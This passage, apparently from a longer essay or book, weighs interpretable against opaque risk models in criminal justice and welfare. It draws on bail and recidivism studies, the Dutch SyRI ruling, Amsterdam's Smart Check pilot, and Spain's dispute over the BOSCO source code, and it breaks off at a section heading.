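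All these methods were weak. About 48 percent of the defendants reoffended according to the data, so a rule that predicted "no" for everyone would have been right 52 percent of the time. The sample was also too small to rule out differences in accuracy that would matter in practice. With 1,000 defendants, an accuracy of 65 percent has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and in a court system that makes 100,000 decisions a year, even one point amounts to 1,000 decisions.

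Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, had already searched data on defendants from the same Florida county for a model short enough to read aloud. Their program, CORELS, produced these rules for predicting an arrest within two years, with the first one that fits deciding the case:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
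2. If the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. If the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

CORELS generated these rules automatically. From a set of possible conditions, it searches for the ordered list of rules that minimizes errors on past cases plus a penalty for each rule, which keeps the list short. There are far too many lists to try them all, so the program calculates the lowest total that any completion of an unfinished list could reach. If it has already found a list with a lower total, it discards the unfinished list and all its completions. When nothing remains to search, the best list found is provably the best of its kind on those data.

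On cases that the program had not used for training, the rules were right 66.5 percent of the time and COMPAS 66.0 percent. This is good evidence that the method Northpointe kept secret was no more accurate than the rules. But COMPAS appears to be a fixed formula, so rules that match it may not match the best machine-learning system. The team's comparison with random forests is a more direct test of the objection. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, which makes it hard to read, and it was no more accurate on these data than the rule lists.

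The proof of optimality covers only lists made from the given conditions and judged on the training data, so a different type of model could still do better. Angelino and colleagues also warn against using the rules to set policy, because the rules don't account for the difference in harm between jailing someone who poses no danger and releasing someone who does.

Readable rules can still be unfair. A 19-year-old man with no record gets a "yes" solely because of his age and sex. Anyone can see this and object, whereas the Wisconsin Supreme Court never found out how COMPAS used Loomis's sex.

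### A bail checklist worked by hand

*Simple Rules for Complex Decisions* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2017) tests a checklist for the decision Owen's judge has to make. The checklist uses a defendant's age and the number of court dates they have already missed to estimate the risk that they will miss a court date.

| Age | Points | Earlier missed court dates | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | 8 | None | 0 |
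| 21 to 25 | 6 | One | 6 |
| 26 to 30 | 4 | Two | 8 |
| 31 to 50 | 2 | Three | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | Four or more | 10 |

In one version of the rule, the judge releases everyone who scores below 10.5 and sets bail for everyone else. Suppose Owen is 23 and the court's records show that he missed one court date. He scores 6 for his age and 6 for the missed date, a total of 12, so the judge sets bail, and he stays in jail if he cannot pay. If another man missed that date, Owen's correct score is 6 and he should be released. He can find the mistake by reading two lines of the table. He can also see that at 26, with the same record, he would have scored 4 + 6 = 10 and been released. His lawyer may then ask why a three-year difference in age should decide whether he is released.

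Jung and colleagues used logistic regression, as in the French benefit score, to fit a weight to each age group and each number of missed dates. To get the points, they multiplied all the weights by the same amount so that the largest became 10, then rounded them to whole numbers. For example, if the largest weight were 2.0, a weight of 1.2 would become 10 × 1.2 / 2.0 = 6 points.

Their data covered 165,000 nonviolent cases from a large American city between 2010 and 2015. They used a third to build the models and the rest to evaluate them. For comparison, they trained a random forest on all 64 facts in the records except race. The two-factor checklist and the forest performed almost identically at every release rate.

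Judges had released 69 percent of defendants without bail, and 13.3 percent of all defendants missed a court date. With the threshold at 10.5, the checklist would release 84 percent without bail, reducing the share facing bail from 31 to 16 percent, and an estimated 13.6 percent of all defendants would miss court. This gain is of the same order as the one in New York, though Jung and colleagues measured how often judges set bail rather than how many people were in jail.

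Judges' inconsistency again explains part of the result. Some judges released more than 90 percent of defendants and others only half. Judges released young defendants who had missed four or more court dates about as often as older defendants who had missed one.

This study is better evidence against the accuracy objection than the Florida comparisons because it compares a checklist with a strong opaque model, on many more cases. Some outcomes are still missing, because where the rule would release someone for whom a judge had set bail, the researchers had to estimate what that person would have done. They checked how much their estimates would change if judges had relied on an unrecorded fact that doubled a defendant's odds of release and also doubled or halved the odds of missing court. The estimates typically changed by about half a percentage point, and tripling the odds changed them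 by about one point.

The results also don't extend to violent charges, which the data excluded, or to the danger a defendant poses, which judges in that jurisdiction could not legally consider. A checklist that predicts missed court dates well could be poor at predicting violence.

### When algorithms beat people

Dressel and Farid's experiment seemed to suggest that courts could do without prediction software. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated it and got nearly the same result, with 64 percent accuracy for people and 65 percent for COMPAS, but they suspected that the original design had made the task unusually easy. Participants saw only a few facts, all useful. After each answer they learned whether they had been right, which judges seldom do. And almost half of the defendants had reoffended, so people who naturally guessed a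 rate of about fifty-fifty were close to correct.

Lin and colleagues varied these conditions with 645 participants and 32,250 predictions. They added data on violent rearrest in Florida and on two groups under supervision elsewhere, whom officials had assessed with a risk checklist called the LSI-R. On violent rearrest, COMPAS was right 89 percent of the time. Participants who received feedback were right 83 percent of the time, but those who didn't were right only 60 percent of the time because they greatly overestimated the risk.

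The 89 percent accuracy is no better than predicting that nobody would be rearrested for violence, since only 11 percent of those defendants were. Lin and colleagues therefore also examined how well each method ranked people by risk. In one supervised group, 9 percent later returned to prison or jail. When participants got ten additional facts, on subjects such as work and drug use, the half of the group they considered riskiest included 58 percent of those who returned, hardly better than chance. The figure was 74 percent for the LSI-R and 80 percent for the researchers' own model.

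These results are a good reason not to replace a score with a judge's intuition. They are weaker evidence against explanation, since the LSI-R is a checklist and the researchers' model was a logistic regression, and both can give a person a table of reasons. The participants were not judges, and *Man and machine* adds that such laboratory tasks are far removed from court, where judges have to deal with police reports, victims' statements and clinical assessments. Some researchers who had worked on the earlier study contested the new results, according to Scientific American, but both sides could agree that neither people nor algorithms predict reoffending especially well.

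A more accurate score also improves decisions only if judges use it properly. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang) found that 90 percent of the judges studied did worse than a bail algorithm when they overrode its recommendation, and that most made overrides no better than random ones. Explanation could also make decisions less accurate, because a judge who can read the checklist may feel more confident about departing from it, even when the departure is a mistake. But a judge who can see that the checklist ignores, say, a defendant's new job has a better chance of overriding it for a good reason. Testing a model's accuracy on old records cannot show which effect is larger.

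### Why a short formula can be enough

Someone with many arrests is also likely to have many convictions and court dates, so a model that already includes one of these counts gains little from the others. Whether someone is arrested next year is also partly unpredictable, because it depends on things that aren't in their file, such as whom they meet, whether they find work and where the police patrol. A complex model can find patterns that a checklist misses, but with a few thousand cases, many of those patterns are coincidences that won't recur.

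Rounding a model's weights discards information, but it can also keep the model from fitting chance patterns in the data. *Psychological AI* presents the method of Jung and colleagues as an example of giving up precision to predict better under uncertainty.

Jung and colleagues analyse the loss mathematically. They measure performance by the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who does the predicted thing has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. They treat a simplified score as the full model's score plus random noise. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, the result is

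AUC of the simple score = Φ( Φ⁻¹(A) / √(1 + γ) )

where *A* is the AUC of the full model, γ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the full scores within each group, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose that simplifying the model adds a quarter as much variance as the scores already had, so γ = 0.25. A full model with an AUC of 0.70 then falls to about 0.68. Even when γ = 1, which means as much noise as original variation, the AUC falls only to about 0.64. The same amount of noise takes a model from 0.92 to 0.84, a larger loss. Approximation costs less, in other words, where even the best model is mediocre, as models of reoffending tend to be.

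The formula doesn't guarantee a small γ, because leaving out an important factor can add a lot of noise. *Predicting criminal offence in adolescents who exhibit antisocial behaviour* followed 679 young people from a trial of family therapy, 43 percent of whom had a police record of offending over the next 18 months. A model using only the number of offences in the previous year had an AUC of 0.667, while logistic regression with several factors reached 0.822. The larger model still gives every factor a weight that people can read, though its table would take longer to explain to a teenager.

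Jung and colleagues also found a gap in accuracy outside the courts, when they tested their method on 22 public datasets about subjects such as credit, heart disease and mushrooms. Rules with at most five factors had an average AUC of 0.87, about the same as logistic regression with all the factors, but random forests averaged 0.92. They regard the difference as smaller than one might have thought. It can also look large, because the forests misrank 8 in 100 pairs of positive and negative cases and the short rules misrank 13, which is over 60 percent more. Whether interpretable models match opaque ones therefore needs to be tested separately for each decision.

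### Text, long records and newer models

Simple models are unlikely to match complex ones when the input is a photograph, a recording or pages of free text. A checklist needs facts already recorded in columns, and no short list of points can identify a face from its pixels. Jung and colleagues deliberately left image recognition out of their 22 tests. In welfare, *Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources* (Esnaashari, Bright and colleagues, 2023) describes a programme in Togo that used patterns in mobile phone data to find the poorest people for cash payments during the Covid-19 pandemic. Raw phone records contain thousands of calls, and a short checklist would probably lose much of the information in them. An agency that insisted on a checklist might have to leave out poor people about whom it had no other data.

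Much larger datasets can also favour complex models. A pattern that combines four facts may appear in only a handful of 2,000 cases, but in thousands out of a million. A random forest had no advantage on the 165,000 bail cases, presumably because there were still too few cases or because the 64 columns held little more predictive information.

All the comparisons with COMPAS and the bail checklist date from 2020 or earlier, and prediction methods for tables have improved since. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025), by Noah Hollmann and colleagues, introduced TabPFN, a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables before being applied to real ones. On datasets of up to 10,000 rows, it outperformed carefully tuned ensembles of decision trees on average. That weakens the older assumption that complex models can't beat simple ones on small tables.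 The average covers many subjects, so TabPFN may not improve predictions of rearrests or missed court dates, where chance may severely limit the accuracy of every method. But an authority that cites CORELS today should rerun the comparison with a current method.

Court records are longer and more detailed than the tables in the early studies. In *From Arraignment to Resolution*, Rosen and Culotta (2026) built a model from 2,533 criminal cases with 19,459 hearings in a mid-sized American city. It uses a small language model to process the clerks' notes, combines them with facts about the charges and the defendant, and predicts what will happen at the next hearing, such as a guilty plea or a bond decision. The main network is a transformer, the design also used in large language models.

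Rosen and Culotta compared how well this model and a simpler neural network predicted the outcome of a case. The simpler network had only the data available at the first hearing. They measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of actual outcomes that the model finds. The model with the full history scored 0.57, and the simpler one scored 0.49. This is some evidence that a long record with text contains information that a snapshot lacks.

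This result is not yet evidence that the extra accuracy requires opacity, because the transformer had more information as well as a different design, and the comparison didn't include a readable model with the same history. An older type of network did about as well as the transformer when given the same hearings. The transformer also predicts what courts decide, not whether people reoffend, so even perfect predictions would reproduce judges' mistakes. Rosen and Culotta offer it as a tool for people who monitor courts.

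Language models could be substantially more accurate than checklists if they extracted useful facts from police reports or clinical assessments that nobody had entered in a table. Some of that gain might be compatible with explanation. A language model could read a file and record that the defendant has a job and a fixed address, and a checklist could then give points for each. Owen could dispute either entry without knowing how the model had read the file. This would not work if the model's advantage came from subtle combinations of words that nobody could turn into a list of facts.

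### Rudin's rule and its critics

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, but she claims only that it does not necessarily exist. She argues that when data are in a table with meaningful columns and have been carefully prepared, there is often no significant difference in performance between complex and simple models. She grants that deep learning has a major advantage with images, but thinks researchers can build some interpretability into those models without losing accuracy.

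She argues that interpretability can improve accuracy, drawing partly on work on New York City's electricity grid, where her team tried to predict failures from messy records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the methods differed by at most 1 percent. The larger improvements came when people could read a model, notice that something in it made no sense, correct the data and try again.

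Rudin also suggests why agencies keep buying opaque models. A company can charge for each use of a secret score, but would struggle to sell three rules that fit on a card. In her view, researchers have stopped looking for interpretable models because they believe in a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, and their training and software now favour deep learning. She would therefore shift the burden of proof by barring opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker alternative would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

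The stronger rule forbids opacity that brings no benefit, so it doesn't settle cases where the opaque model performs better. In the example of Marta's agency, a network would spare 300 claimants a wrongful stop. Rudin reports that she has never found a high-stakes application that needed a completely opaque model. Her experience is broad, but other people's problems may differ, and an agency with a small budget may not have a specialist who can find the best readable model.

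Other researchers take the trade-off more seriously. In *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) describe deep learning as remarkably accurate but opaque. They identify seven kinds of costs of explanation and consider explanations socially useful only when the total benefits exceed the costs. Esnaashari and colleagues warn that requiring simple models may reduce accuracy or efficiency. These cautions are reasonable, but neither comes with a measurement of the difference in accuracy for welfare decisions. Only two of the 75 studies in the review by Esnaashari and colleagues concerned welfare, so most of the evidence on simple models comes from criminal justice. A benefit agency cannot assume that those results will apply to welfare, even if, like Amsterdam, it chooses an interpretable model to look for fraud.

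A different criticism concerns the word "interpretable". In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Andrew Bell and colleagues tested both sides' assumptions in two public-policy settings. They measured accuracy in the usual way, and measured explainability by asking participants to predict a model's output, identify its most important factor, and rate their own understanding of it.

Bell and colleagues found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. They also found that people did not reliably understand the supposedly interpretable models better than the opaque ones. This may be because even a small decision tree or a linear formula can be hard for a non-specialist to use, or because extra information about a model sometimes confused people and made them do worse.

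This result suggests that publishing a formula isn't enough, but it doesn't mean opaque models are as easy to contest. A participant who correctly names an opaque model's most important factor has understood a general tendency, whereas Owen needs to know whether a particular missed date added 6 points to his own score. His lawyer can calculate that exactly from a checklist, even if Owen can't. An after-the-fact explanation of a neural network could give the lawyer the wrong reason for the score, even if the lawyer understood every word.

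Rudin's reporting requirement would at least show how much accuracy, if any, an agency loses by using a model it can explain. Before replacing its formula with a network, Marta's agency would have to publish how many people each wrongly flags. Legislators could then ask whether a better checklist would close any gap, and claimants could say whether they would accept the remaining errors in return for an explanation.

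## Welfare fraud detection in the Netherlands

Dutch authorities have used both secret risk scores and an understandable one to detect benefit fraud. The national government did not disclose how SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "risk indication system") worked to the public, Parliament or the judges who struck down its legal basis in 2020. Amsterdam built a machine-learning model whose calculations people could follow, let outsiders examine it, and abandoned it in 2023 after testing it on real benefit applications.

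### How SyRI chose people to investigate

SyRI let public bodies combine their records to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud, or breaking labour law. Officials were already combining records before SyRI got a legal basis in 2014. In a project that began in 2005, they compared water companies' records with the declared living arrangements of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) recounts that Parliament adopted the SyRI legislation without debate, although the data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on bills, had warned that it hardly limited the personal data officials could collect.

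The rules listed 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property, housing, education, debts and pensions. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how a project ran:

1. Two or more bodies, such as a city and the tax administration, asked the Minister of Social Affairs to apply SyRI, usually to one neighbourhood.
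2. A foundation called the Information Bureau combined their files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes.
3. The bureau's software compared the coded records with a risk model. Each risk indicator carried points, with more points for rarer circumstances. A person, company or address that reached a preset total became a potential hit.
4. The bureau restored the identities behind the hits and sent them to the ministry's inspectorate, where analysts decided which ones deserved investigation.
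5. The minister sent risk reports to the bodies taking part and kept them in a register for up to two years.

The government announced each project in its official gazette, but nobody had to tell people that they had been named in a risk report. They would find out only if they asked to see the register or came under investigation.

The state called SyRI a "simple decision tree" and denied that it used machine learning, which would make it a fixed formula. The judges assumed this was true but could not check it, because the state withheld the indicators, the model and the analysts' method. The law also allowed machine learning to be used later.

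The government published a few sample indicators: two people claiming benefits at separate addresses while living together, a bank balance rising sharply within a year, and one person having several garages and registering several vehicles in a short time. It refused to give Parliament the full list because potential fraudsters might use it to avoid detection.

### From secrecy to a breach of privacy

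A coalition of civil-society groups sued, and the country's largest trade union federation joined them. They relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A state may interfere with private life only if it acts under a law, has a legitimate purpose, and does no more than is necessary in a democratic society. The last condition requires a fair balance between the public benefit and the intrusion.

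The judges agreed with the state that fighting fraud was a legitimate purpose and a pressing need, and that the government should use new technology for it. They decided the case on whether the state had struck a fair balance between detecting fraud and protecting privacy.

The judges found that a risk report affects a person significantly even if no penalty follows, since several agencies can use it and the police can ask for it. The law therefore had to contain safeguards against arbitrary use. But the judges could not tell which facts justified suspicion, how the inspectorate had validated the model, or whether the model treated low income or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud. This last gap was serious because officials had applied SyRI only in "problem districts". People could hardly defend themselves against a report without knowing its basis, and those whose records produced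 no report could not find out whether officials had processed their records properly.

The judges also objected that no independent body assessed in advance whether a project needed so much data. Without insight into the model, or other safeguards to compensate, they could not conclude that the intrusion was proportionate. They declared the SyRI rules non-binding.

The court in The Hague did not find that SyRI discriminated or that any indicator was a poor one. Its decision depended on who should bear the consequences of not knowing how the system worked. The Wisconsin Supreme Court did not know how COMPAS used Eric Loomis's sex, and it ruled against him because he had not proved his claim. The court in The Hague ruled against the Dutch state, which had created the uncertainty by choosing secrecy. The Dutch approach seems fairer, since a claimant cannot produce evidence that only the government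 holds.

The SyRI ruling is narrower than its reputation suggests. The judges wrote that using risk profiles to choose whom to inspect does not in itself violate Article 8, and they left in place a general provision that lets agencies exchange data. They did not decide whether a risk report was an automated decision under EU data protection law. They also refused to order the state to disclose the risk models from two projects, partly because the groups could seek them through a separate administrative procedure, and SyRI's formula was still secret when the system ended.

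The government did not appeal. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius think similar systems could survive in court if the state were more open about them, and they note that SyRI apparently never uncovered much fraud. The judges referred to other safeguards, which suggests that an authority might be allowed to keep a formula from the public if an independent body could test it.

### Would fraudsters adapt?

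The state defends secrecy by arguing that disclosure would help people game the system, which is plausible for some inputs. Suppose an agency uses low water consumption to find couples who live together but claim benefits as two single people. If the deception earned a couple 3,600 euros a year and running the tap in the empty flat cost 100 euros a year (both figures are invented), a couple who learned about the indicator would have a strong financial incentive to run the tap.

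Suppose the indicator flags 600 homes. In 200 of them the tenant lives elsewhere, and in the other 400 an honest tenant uses little water. If the agency publishes the indicator and half of the dishonest tenants start running their taps, inspectors will find 100 frauds in 500 visits, and their success rate will fall from one in three to one in five. The honest tenants will still be visited, even though a flag is now weaker evidence of fraud, so gaming harms them as well as the agency.

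Other inputs would respond differently:

| Input | Can a claimant change it? | Likely effect of publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Water use | Yes, cheaply | Dishonest claimants fake it |
| Sharp rise in bank balance | Partly, by holding cash or using a relative's account | Some people hide money better, at the risk of losing it |
| Age or past fines | No | None |
| "Single" for one benefit, "married" for another | Yes, by correcting a form | Honest people fix mistakes; a dishonest couple may give up the smaller claim to protect the larger one |
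| Registered address that differs from the real one | Yes, by registering truthfully | The claimant loses money she was not entitled to |

In the last row, the claimant adapts as the state wants, by registering truthfully. This removes the fraud, so it does not meet all four of Cofone and Strandburg's conditions for a serious danger of gaming, as water use does.

European human rights law requires rules clear enough for people to adjust their conduct to them. A driver must therefore be able to learn the speed limit, but it doesn't follow that she must know where the police are waiting. The economist Edward Lazear showed in 2006 that keeping those locations secret is not always the best policy. Secrecy makes drivers slow down everywhere if there are many police or the fines are high. But if there are few police and the fines are low, drivers who don't know where the checks are will speed everywhere,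 and announcing the locations would make them slow down at those places. A fraud office with few inspectors might likewise prevent more false claims by announcing that it compares addresses than by relying on people's fear of an unknown formula. The state gave the Hague judges no verifiable information showing which situation applied to SyRI.

The risk of gaming is also a reason to hide particular facts from particular people. A dishonest claimant who knew the points and the threshold for investigation could keep her total just below it, but knowing the model's error rates would not help her. Showing the indicators to an auditor in confidence does not help anyone cheat, and the New Jersey court in *Pickett* arranged access to DNA software on that principle.

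An explanation given to one person after an investigation falls in between. If Marta's agency told her that her changes of address had counted against her, she could correct the record. Over time, though, claimants could compare their letters and work out much of the formula. An agency worried about this could name the entries that triggered the check but withhold the points and the threshold. A claimant could then spot a form logged late by mistake, but couldn't tell whether the mistake changed the result.

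### The childcare benefits scandal

In 2019, during the SyRI lawsuit, the public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of people claiming childcare benefits. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Families fell into debt and some into poverty, and the government resigned in 2021.

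Parents could not find out why officials suspected them. Some who asked for their files received pages that were mostly blacked out. The risk model used machine learning, and Amnesty International reported in 2021 that even the officials who reviewed its flags got no explanation for a high score. An explanation might have revealed much earlier that the model used nationality. It would have done less about the harshest part of the scheme. Officials reclaimed a family's entire benefit over small paperwork mistakes, and a parent who knew which signature was missing would still have owed the full debt.

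### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, in 2019. A caseworker reads every application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening, flag fewer people, and find a larger share of the applications with errors.

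Dutch cities had already had problems with fraud detection tools. Amsterdam and Leiden had used a "Fraud Scorecard" whose risk factors included gender, parenthood and neighbourhood. Rotterdam's model scored people on factors such as their mental health history and the languages they spoke. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, found the model biased against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch, and reported that few of those under investigation realised that a system had flagged them.

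Smart Check used an explainable boosting machine, an interpretable form of machine learning. The program learns from past cases how the risk changes with each input, and records this as a separate curve. To score an application, it reads one value from each curve and adds them:

*s* = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*₁₅(*x*₁₅)

Here *b* is a starting value, *x*₁ is the first input, and *f*₁ is its curve. Some models of this kind also have terms for pairs of inputs. The program then converts the sum, *s*, into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)). The city flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

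Suppose *b* is −0.5, an applicant's several addresses add 0.6, her savings add 0.3, and the other inputs cancel out. The sum is 0.4 and the score is 0.60, so the model flags her. If the city has recorded someone else's savings under her name, the correct sum is 0.1 and the score is 0.52, below the threshold. If someone gave her the values, she could check this almost as easily as Marta can check her points. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the model in the Dutch Algorithm Register, promises to make clear which data led to a flag and describes training for staff, but does not mention an explanation for applicants.

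The 15 inputs included earlier benefit applications, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They trained the model on about 3,400 earlier investigations.

### What the consultations changed

The city consulted its data protection officer, an independent privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, all of which approved. The developers first met with the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and their advocates, in late 2021, and then reduced the number of inputs and dropped age. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the project, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

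An explanation could not have answered that objection, because the council had understood the proposal and rejected it. Its members' influence on the inputs is still evidence for early disclosure, since people could argue about age only after the city told them it was on the list. Amsterdam's elected councillors had less opportunity to object because they learned about the project only in March 2023, the month officials had set for the start of the live trial.

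### Testing the model for bias

Before using the model on anyone, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts reinvestigate those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* shows how much the result depended on what one meant by fairness. These are its figures for the original model:

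| What the model did | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Flagged wrongly, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Flagged, among people whose application needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Was wrong, among the people it flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against foreigners and the last suggests bias against Dutch citizens. If one group's applications really need investigation more often than the other's, no model that makes false accusations can equalise all four measures across the groups. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That was a defensible value judgment, but someone wrongly under investigation might prefer the third measure, which compares people who did nothing to deserve a check.

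By the city's measure, the model wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The developers corrected this by reweighting the training data. They gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less among past cases that had needed investigation, and did the reverse among cases that had not. This weakened the association in the data between the circumstances of non-Western applicants and errors.

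After the correction, the difference between Western and non-Western applicants nearly disappeared. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But the correction widened the gap in how often flags were wrong, and the model showed an even stronger tendency to flag innocent full-time parents more often than other people.

The city had also tested its caseworkers, which few authorities do before they automate a task. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens. A fair assessment of the model therefore had to compare its errors with theirs.

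### The live pilot

In mid-2023 the model screened nearly 1,600 real applications. Staff checked each flag, and other officials made the final decisions. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and about the same share of its flags were worth investigating. The bias had also reversed. Women were 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch citizens were more likely than foreigners to be.

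The model failed partly because more than half of its training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of applicants. A model trained on such a sample will overestimate how common problems are in the general population. Lighthouse Reports thinks that a higher threshold could easily have reduced the number of flags. A deeper problem was that the training labels came from earlier investigators' judgements, which the city admitted were open to interpretation.

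The reversal of the bias is harder to interpret, partly because the pilot was small. If equal numbers of men and women applied and the model wrongly flagged 150 people, a 22 percent difference would mean about 82 women and 68 men, which could easily happen by chance. The pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about 12 more months of testing. This made statistical sense, but it would have meant investigating more real applicants, some of them wrongly flagged.

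Rutger Groot Wassink, the Amsterdam official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 and later said it would have been very hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The city estimated it had spent about 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for Deloitte. Screening went back to the caseworkers, whose bias the city had measured but not corrected. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions but has postponed it several times, according to the Pulitzer Center.

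Smart Check was an explainable model, but it was neither accurate nor demonstrably fair. Anyone could follow its arithmetic, but its curves could not reveal the bias by nationality because nationality was not an input. The city found the bias by comparing outcomes between groups, as Elanor Taylor recommends. An applicant given a full table of her own values could have corrected a wrong savings figure, but the table would not have shown her how often the model was wrong about people like her.

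The failure is weak evidence against interpretable models, though. The city did not test an opaque model on the same applications, and unreliable labels from an unrepresentative sample would have caused errors in a neural network too. Openness also made the failure easier to study. Amsterdam gave journalists several versions of the model and ran their tests on data that privacy law prevented it from releasing. Nobody outside the government could run such tests on SyRI.

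A simpler formula can have the same fault. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) examined the scores used to check students who received a higher grant for living away from their parents. Its method groups people with similar characteristics and looks for groups with unusual results, so an auditor does not need to know anyone's ethnic origin. The results indicated the same disparities that earlier investigations had found between students of Dutch origin and students with a non-European migration background.

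### The Dutch algorithm register

The Netherlands now has a national algorithm register, a public website where government bodies describe the algorithms they use. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) presents it as a leading example, alongside the country's Open Government Act and a procedure for assessing an algorithm's effect on fundamental rights before officials use it. Only 18 percent of the countries in the index require any disclosure of government AI systems.

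The register is a form of system disclosure. Marta could learn from it that a fraud score exists, what kinds of data go into it and where to complain, but not her own score. The register would have answered some of the Hague judges' questions about SyRI, such as which data a project used, but an entry without indicators or validation results would not have resolved their main objection.

Research on the register is mostly critical of its value to the public. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines a municipal register that lists 18 systems in use and two retired ones. One of them, Avola, is a fixed set of rules that helps caseworkers apply the law on welfare eligibility. Eight participants from the municipality, civil-society organisations and ombudsmen's offices mapped how Avola works in practice and identified dangers that the register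 alone did not reveal, including wrongful refusals that claimants could not contest. With so few participants, the study cannot show how common such problems are. Auditors in Rotterdam had already concluded that it was unclear whom their city's register was meant to inform.

Some critics would therefore write the entries for ombudsmen, regulators and advocacy groups, who have the time and expertise to use them. Publishing the entries may also improve an agency's conduct, since staff have to list their systems and consider the risks before filling in the form.

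An entry is useful only if someone keeps it accurate. The city's page on Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, correctly lists the model as out of use. But it still states that the model treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics and is better than staff at recognising applications worth investigating. The city expected this before the pilot, and the entry does not include the pilot's results.

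## Benefit source code in Spain and France

The authority that runs a program writes the description of it in an algorithm register. Campaigners in Spain and France wanted something they could check for themselves, so they asked for the source code, the instructions that programmers write for the computer. Releasing source code is a form of system disclosure. An expert can learn from the code exactly how the program treats everybody's data, but it contains nothing about the person whose benefit the program refused.

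### How BOSCO decides who gets a discount

Spain gives vulnerable households a discount on their electricity bills, and since November 2017 a program called BOSCO has decided who qualifies. *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), a ruling by Spain's Supreme Court, describes the rules. Most people qualify because their income is below a limit that depends on household size and on circumstances such as disability. Some groups, including large families, qualify whatever they earn. The discount is 35 percent, or 50 percent for the poorest.

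People apply to an electricity company, where an employee enters their details into BOSCO. The program checks the details against official records and reports that the applicant meets the requirements, does not meet them, or cannot be checked. The company must follow the result and never sees the records. BOSCO is a fixed set of rules, not a machine-learning system. Its programmers tried to translate a regulation into code.

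BOSCO gives a reason only when it cannot complete the check. An applicant who fails can complain to the consumer services, but she has to guess which requirement she failed.

Civio, a Spanish non-profit that monitors public institutions, asked the ministry in September 2018 for BOSCO's technical specification, test results and source code. The ministry did not reply. In February 2019 the Transparency Council, which reviews such refusals, ordered the ministry to release everything except the code. Civio received a functional analysis, which explains what the program does, and a set of test cases, which list types of applicant and how the program should respond to each.

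Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* describes errors the group revealed in 2019 that kept eligible people from getting the discount. As examples, Civio told the courts that BOSCO refused widows and required a consent from large families that the regulation did not. Civio found both problems without the source code, and wanted access to it to check for others.

### Property, security and need

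The government made three main arguments for secrecy. One was that the state owned the copyright in BOSCO and that anyone with the code could copy the program.

Another was security. The official in charge of the ministry's computer systems warned that attackers could study the code for flaws that nobody else had discovered. The ministry's staff might not notice an intrusion through such a flaw, and no software company would have a fix ready. BOSCO is connected to tax and social security records and handles information about disability and gender violence. The National Cryptologic Centre, a government security body, added that disclosing source code makes any application's vulnerabilities more severe.

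The government also argued that nobody needed the code, because a person whom BOSCO wrongly refuses can win by proving that she meets the legal requirements, whether or not the program malfunctioned. A judge accepted the government's arguments in December 2021, adding that the documents Civio already had showed how the program worked, and that people whose eligibility BOSCO could not calculate only had to send in more papers. (The version of the rules quoted by the Tribunal Supremo, however, tells the company to reject such an application and state why.) An appeal court agreed with the judge in April 2024.

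The argument about need is sound for an applicant who knows the rules and is confident that the computer is wrong. It is much weaker for the many people who would assume a refusal was correct and never complain. A successful complaint by one widow also does not correct the program for other widows.

### The Supreme Court's reasons

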